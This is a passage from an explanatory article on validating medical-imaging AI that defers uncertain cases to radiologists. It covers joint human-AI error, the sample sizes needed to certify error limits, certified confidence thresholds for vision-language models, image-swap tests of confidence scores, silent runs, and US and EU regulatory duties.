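With a separate test set for each scanner, the hospital can measure how often the AI fails on that scanner and how often each gate stops those failures. It can then calculate the result for any mix of scanners, whereas a single pooled test gives the result only for the mix it contained.

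### Counting the human's mistakes

So far the example treats every caught error as a corrected one, but the radiologist who reads a deferred exam may also get it wrong. Suppose radiologists are wrong on 5% of all exams and on 10% of the exams that the output gate defers, because cases that confuse the AI are often hard for people too. With 5% of exams from the new scanner, the total errors are:

| | AI's errors | Radiologists' errors | Total |
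|---|---|---|---|
| AI reads everything | 480 | 0 | 480 |
| Input gate | 371 | about 46 | about 417 |
| Output gate | 280 | 100 | 380 |
| Radiologists read everything | 0 | 500 | 500 |

Deferring a group of cases reduces errors only if people are wrong on those cases less often than the AI. Deferring the input gate's 475 false alarms on known scanners adds about five errors, because radiologists get about 24 of those exams wrong and the AI would have got 19 wrong. The gate is still worthwhile because radiologists get only about 22 of the other 450 deferred exams wrong, compared with about 90 for the AI.

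Measures that count only the AI's errors, such as the AURC, leave all this out. With any reasonable confidence score, the AI's error rate keeps falling as it defers more, so by that standard the best AI would answer almost nothing. Konuk and colleagues proposed adding the two kinds of error at each level of coverage τ:

joint risk(τ) = (AI's errors on answered cases + doctors' errors on deferred cases) / all cases

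At τ = 1 this is the AI's own error rate, and at τ = 0 it is the doctors'. If the confidence score is useless, the values in between lie on a straight line. If the score is good, the curve dips below both ends, as in the table.

The ultrasound data suited this analysis because about 14 of 66 doctors had assessed each exam, and laboratory examination of the tissue had established the diagnoses. Konuk and colleagues tried seven ways of building the classifier and its certainty estimate. At its best coverage, each combination of AI and doctors did better than either alone. On exams from machines not used in training, the combination raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, by about 4% over either alone and took 75% less of the doctors' time.

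The best share of cases to defer varied widely between methods. On familiar hospitals and machines, one method did best when it sent 5% of cases to doctors, and another when it sent 40%. Sending more than that made the results worse. Standard measures of the AI were also misleading about the first method, which scored poorly on them but was the best of the seven at supporting doctors.

These peaks are best cases, since a hospital has to choose its threshold before it sees the results. Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on familiar data may not suit a new hospital or machine. The system needed more help from doctors in those settings. The doctors' assessments also came from ordinary reading, so the formula can't account for changes in behaviour when people see that the AI has withheld an answer, such as the missed treatments in the respiratory failure experiment.

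### How many cases are enough

A hospital that finds no errors in 300 accepted cases can be 95% confident that the AI's true error rate on accepted cases is below about 1%. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For other values of n, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

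A few errors quickly raise the upper limit on the true error rate. One error in 300 puts that limit at about 1.6%. Three errors in 300 give an observed rate of 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.6%.

Only accepted cases count towards the 300. In the example, the input gate accepts a tenth of the exams from the new scanner, so the hospital would need 3,000 exams from that scanner to check the answers the AI still gives on them.

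Screening needs a separate calculation because nearly everyone screened is healthy. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, an AI that calls every mammogram normal has an error rate of 0.6%, even though it misses every cancer. A test on 300 mammograms would include about two cancers, too few to show almost anything about how many the AI misses. To show that the AI misses fewer than about 10% of cancers, a test would need to include 30 cancers and the AI would have to find them all. That takes about 5,000 consecutive mammograms, unless the hospital adds stored mammograms from women with known cancers.

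The calculation also assumes that the hospital chose its threshold beforehand. If staff try 100 thresholds on the same 300 cases and keep the one that gives the best result, that result is partly due to luck.

### What a certified threshold costs

A certified threshold allows for that luck. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, tested the approach on vision-language models answering questions about medical images. It works as follows:

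1. Collect local cases with known answers and rank the AI's answers by confidence.
2. Take 100 candidate thresholds, spread evenly over the ranking.
3. For each one, count the accepted answers and the wrong ones among them, and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. Each limit is strict enough that the chance of any of the 100 being too low is at most 5%.
4. Keep the threshold that accepts the most answers while its limit stays within the tolerated error rate. If no threshold qualifies, there is no certificate.

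Allowing for 100 attempts requires many more cases. With the formula that Khanmohammadi and colleagues used for a single model, meeting a 1% limit on the error rate takes about 860 accepted cases without an error instead of 300. A 20% limit takes 39 cases without an error, or nearly 200 if a tenth of the accepted answers are wrong.

Without the allowance, choosing the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping errors at or below 20% on the labelled cases is unreliable. On new questions, the error rate exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 tests. Certified thresholds exceeded the limit in only 1 of 210 tests, with an error rate of 20.3%. A fixed confidence threshold of 0.8, chosen without any local labels, exceeded it in 12 of the 28 tests where it accepted any answers. In the worst of these, 72% of the accepted answers were wrong.

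The study covered five open models and three public collections of questions. A hospital with labelled questions can use them all to certify a threshold for an existing confidence score, or use half to improve the score and half to certify the threshold. The score in the table comes from a probe, a small network that predicts from the model's internal activity whether the model's answer is right. The probe was originally trained on questions about everyday photographs. The figures are for 1,000 labelled questions from SLAKE, a collection about X-rays, CT and MRI scans, with a tolerated error rate of 20%.

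| Model | Correct answers overall | Answers accepted, all labels used for the threshold | Answers accepted, half the labels used to retrain the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 30.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 54.1% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 38.2% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 0% | 0% |

Retraining the probe helped when the hospital had 1,000 labels, but could make results worse when it had fewer. With 500, the hospital could accept 48.7% of Qwen's answers if it used all the labels to set the threshold, but only 5.1% if it used half for retraining, because the score was already good and the remaining 250 labels were too few to certify a threshold that accepted many answers. On questions about pathology images, the existing probe was so poor that no number of labels in the study could certify a threshold for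 it. With 2,500 labels and retraining, one threshold shared by all five models accepted 11.4% of answers.

All these results use a limit that allows up to one in five accepted answers to be wrong, which few hospitals would tolerate for a diagnosis. When the researchers tightened the limit to 10%, no shared threshold qualified in the main experiments, and the best single model had 26.9% of its answers accepted. No threshold qualified at 5%. More labels would help a little, but these models were wrong on at least a quarter of the questions before any abstention. An AI with few confident errors could meet a strict limit with far fewer deferrals.

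Any errors in the answer key also affect the certificates. GPT-5-mini graded the models' answers, and one non-expert who checked 200 free-text answers agreed with it on 96.5%. No clinician reviewed the answers.

The usual measures of a confidence score don't predict how many answers a hospital can accept. On GMAI-MMBench, a broad collection of multiple-choice questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.627 and a simple entropy score had 0.625. At the 20% limit, the probe's shared threshold accepted 2.1% of answers and the entropy score's accepted 7.1%. The number accepted depends on the most confident answers, whereas AUROC covers the whole ranking. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* (Burns, 2026) describes a similar result for two cancer-screening AIs cleared by the US regulator. The one with better overall performance was less safe under the strictest reliability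 requirement.

### Several answers from one patient

The sample-size formulas assume that each case is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose a hospital checks 300 answers, five for each of 60 patients, and finds no errors. If the AI tends to get all five answers for a patient right or all five wrong, the hospital effectively has 60 pieces of evidence, and the upper limit on the error rate is about 5% rather than 1%.

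Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured how treating related answers as independent affects an abstention threshold. Each SLAKE question had five answers, one from each model, and several models could get the same hard question wrong. Treating every answer as independent gave a shared threshold for the original probe that accepted 26.9% of answers, while treating each question as one unit gave a threshold that accepted 6.0%. But on new questions, the first threshold's error rate, averaged over questions, was 20.9%, above the 20% limit, compared with 9.1% for the second.

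The questions weren't independent either, because SLAKE has nearly 12 per image. When the analysis treated each image as the unit, the original probe's threshold accepted nothing. The retrained probe was much less affected, accepting 30.6% instead of 37.6%.

In a hospital, the independent unit should usually be the patient, because the four views in a mammogram, the slices of a CT scan and repeat visits by the same person are related. If the hospital wants to know how the AI will do at other sites, the unit should be the site, because a thousand patients from one new hospital only show how the AI performs at that hospital.

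### Replacing the image

A confidence score could also pass these tests without any information from the image, because some kinds of question are easier than others. To check, Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a classifier on the text of each question and its category in the collection. It predicted which SLAKE answers were right with an AUROC of 0.786, better than the original probe's 0.695. The retrained probe reached 0.835, so it had learned something more, but a large part of its improvement could have come from the questions alone.

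They then tested what happens to confidence when the answer doesn't depend on the image. For 5,000 questions from GMAI-MMBench, they replaced the medical image with each of three unrelated everyday photographs in turn and looked for answers that never changed. These answers were right slightly less often than the rest, so a good confidence score should have been about 1.7 percentage points lower on them.

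Only one of the nine scores, obtained by asking the model whether its own answer was correct, was significantly lower (by 1.4 points). None of the four probes was significantly lower, and two were about 2 points higher. Retraining on medical questions didn't correct this.

The models did generally use the images, since replacing the image with a black one removed 61% of their correct answers. An answer that stays the same after a swap can still be right, and on SLAKE the unchanged answers were right more often than the others. The swap test is therefore more useful for judging a confidence score than for deciding whether to withhold a particular answer. If confidence stays high after a swap, the hospital needs a separate check that the right image has arrived.

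### Silent running and repeat tests

Stored images can't reproduce some conditions in a working hospital, such as the order in which files arrive or the defaults that technicians leave in the header. During a silent run, the AI and its triggers process every new exam while staff work as usual. Google's mammography system ran this way at its London sites, and its thresholds had to be adjusted after about two weeks.

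Validation starts with checking the share of exams that each trigger defers on each machine. Like the recall rate in Grampian, this share can be measured without diagnoses. A machine whose share is far from what was expected needs investigating.

A normal deferral rate doesn't rule out confident errors, so staff also need to compare a random sample of answered exams with the radiologists' reports, and have another reader settle disagreements without knowing which answer came from the AI. A sample of 300 gives the limits calculated above. The silent run can't show how clinicians will respond to an abstention, so the first weeks of real use need close supervision.

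A certificate or test result holds only while new cases resemble the tested ones. In the 10,000-exam example, the error rate with the output gate is 3.1% when the new scanner supplies 5% of exams. A hospital with a 5% error limit would therefore approve the gate, even though 20% of the answers on the new scanner are wrong. If that scanner's share grows to 40%, the overall error rate rises to 9.3% without any change to the AI or its threshold.

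Khanmohammadi and colleagues advise labelling new cases and certifying again after a change of scanner, case mix or style of question. After an upgrade to one scanner, the hospital can retest the AI on images from that scanner alone. An update to the AI itself requires the full set of tests, because it affects every scanner and can change the features and the confidence scores.

### What US and EU rules require

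*Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), requires the labelling of AI that detects or diagnoses disease on medical images to describe the compatible imaging hardware and protocols. The labelling must also warn of situations where the product may fail, such as poor image quality. For triage software, which alerts doctors to urgent scans, the labelling must include the requirements for input images.

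The test data must include enough cases from important subgroups, including those defined by how the images were made, to estimate performance in each. The product labelling must summarise the results by relevant factors such as imaging equipment. A hospital can use this summary to start its list of validated scanners. Local testing matters more if the summary has no separate result for the hospital's scanner model, or one based on only a few cases.

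A June 2026 rule covers AI that takes measurements from images and has a change control plan, which specifies in advance how the developer may modify the product. Under eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, the labelling must include a version history and explain how users will learn of modifications, which helps a hospital decide when to retest. But the plan covers only changes to the AI, not scanner upgrades like the one in Grampian.

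These US rules concern the developer's tests and labelling. They don't require the software to reject an image from incompatible hardware or require hospitals to monitor the AI's results.

The EU's AI Act places duties on hospitals too, but those duties don't yet apply to medical devices. They start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The trade body MedTech Europe wanted these requirements applied only through existing device law, but lawmakers kept medical technology under the Act's high-risk rules (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026).

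Once the rules apply, developers will have to state any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy and, "when appropriate", give specifications for the input data (European Commission, *Article 13*). A scanner that produces unusually low scores seems to be such a circumstance, if the developer knows about it. Developers must also collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 72*). They can build this into the monitoring plans they already have under product law (activeMind.legal, *Article 72*).

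European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and, as far as it controls the input data, ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the hospital has reason to think using the AI as instructed may pose a risk to health, it must suspend use and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. These duties don't include a particular trigger or threshold. Detailed standards could eventually set one, but by October 2026 only one of the AI Act's official standards, on quality management, had appeared.

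Hospitals must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for an abstention rule in breast screening, because interval cancers in the St. Gallen study were found up to a year after the mammogram. A hospital that has deleted its logs by then can't find out whether the AI answered the case, what score it gave or which trigger failed to stop it.
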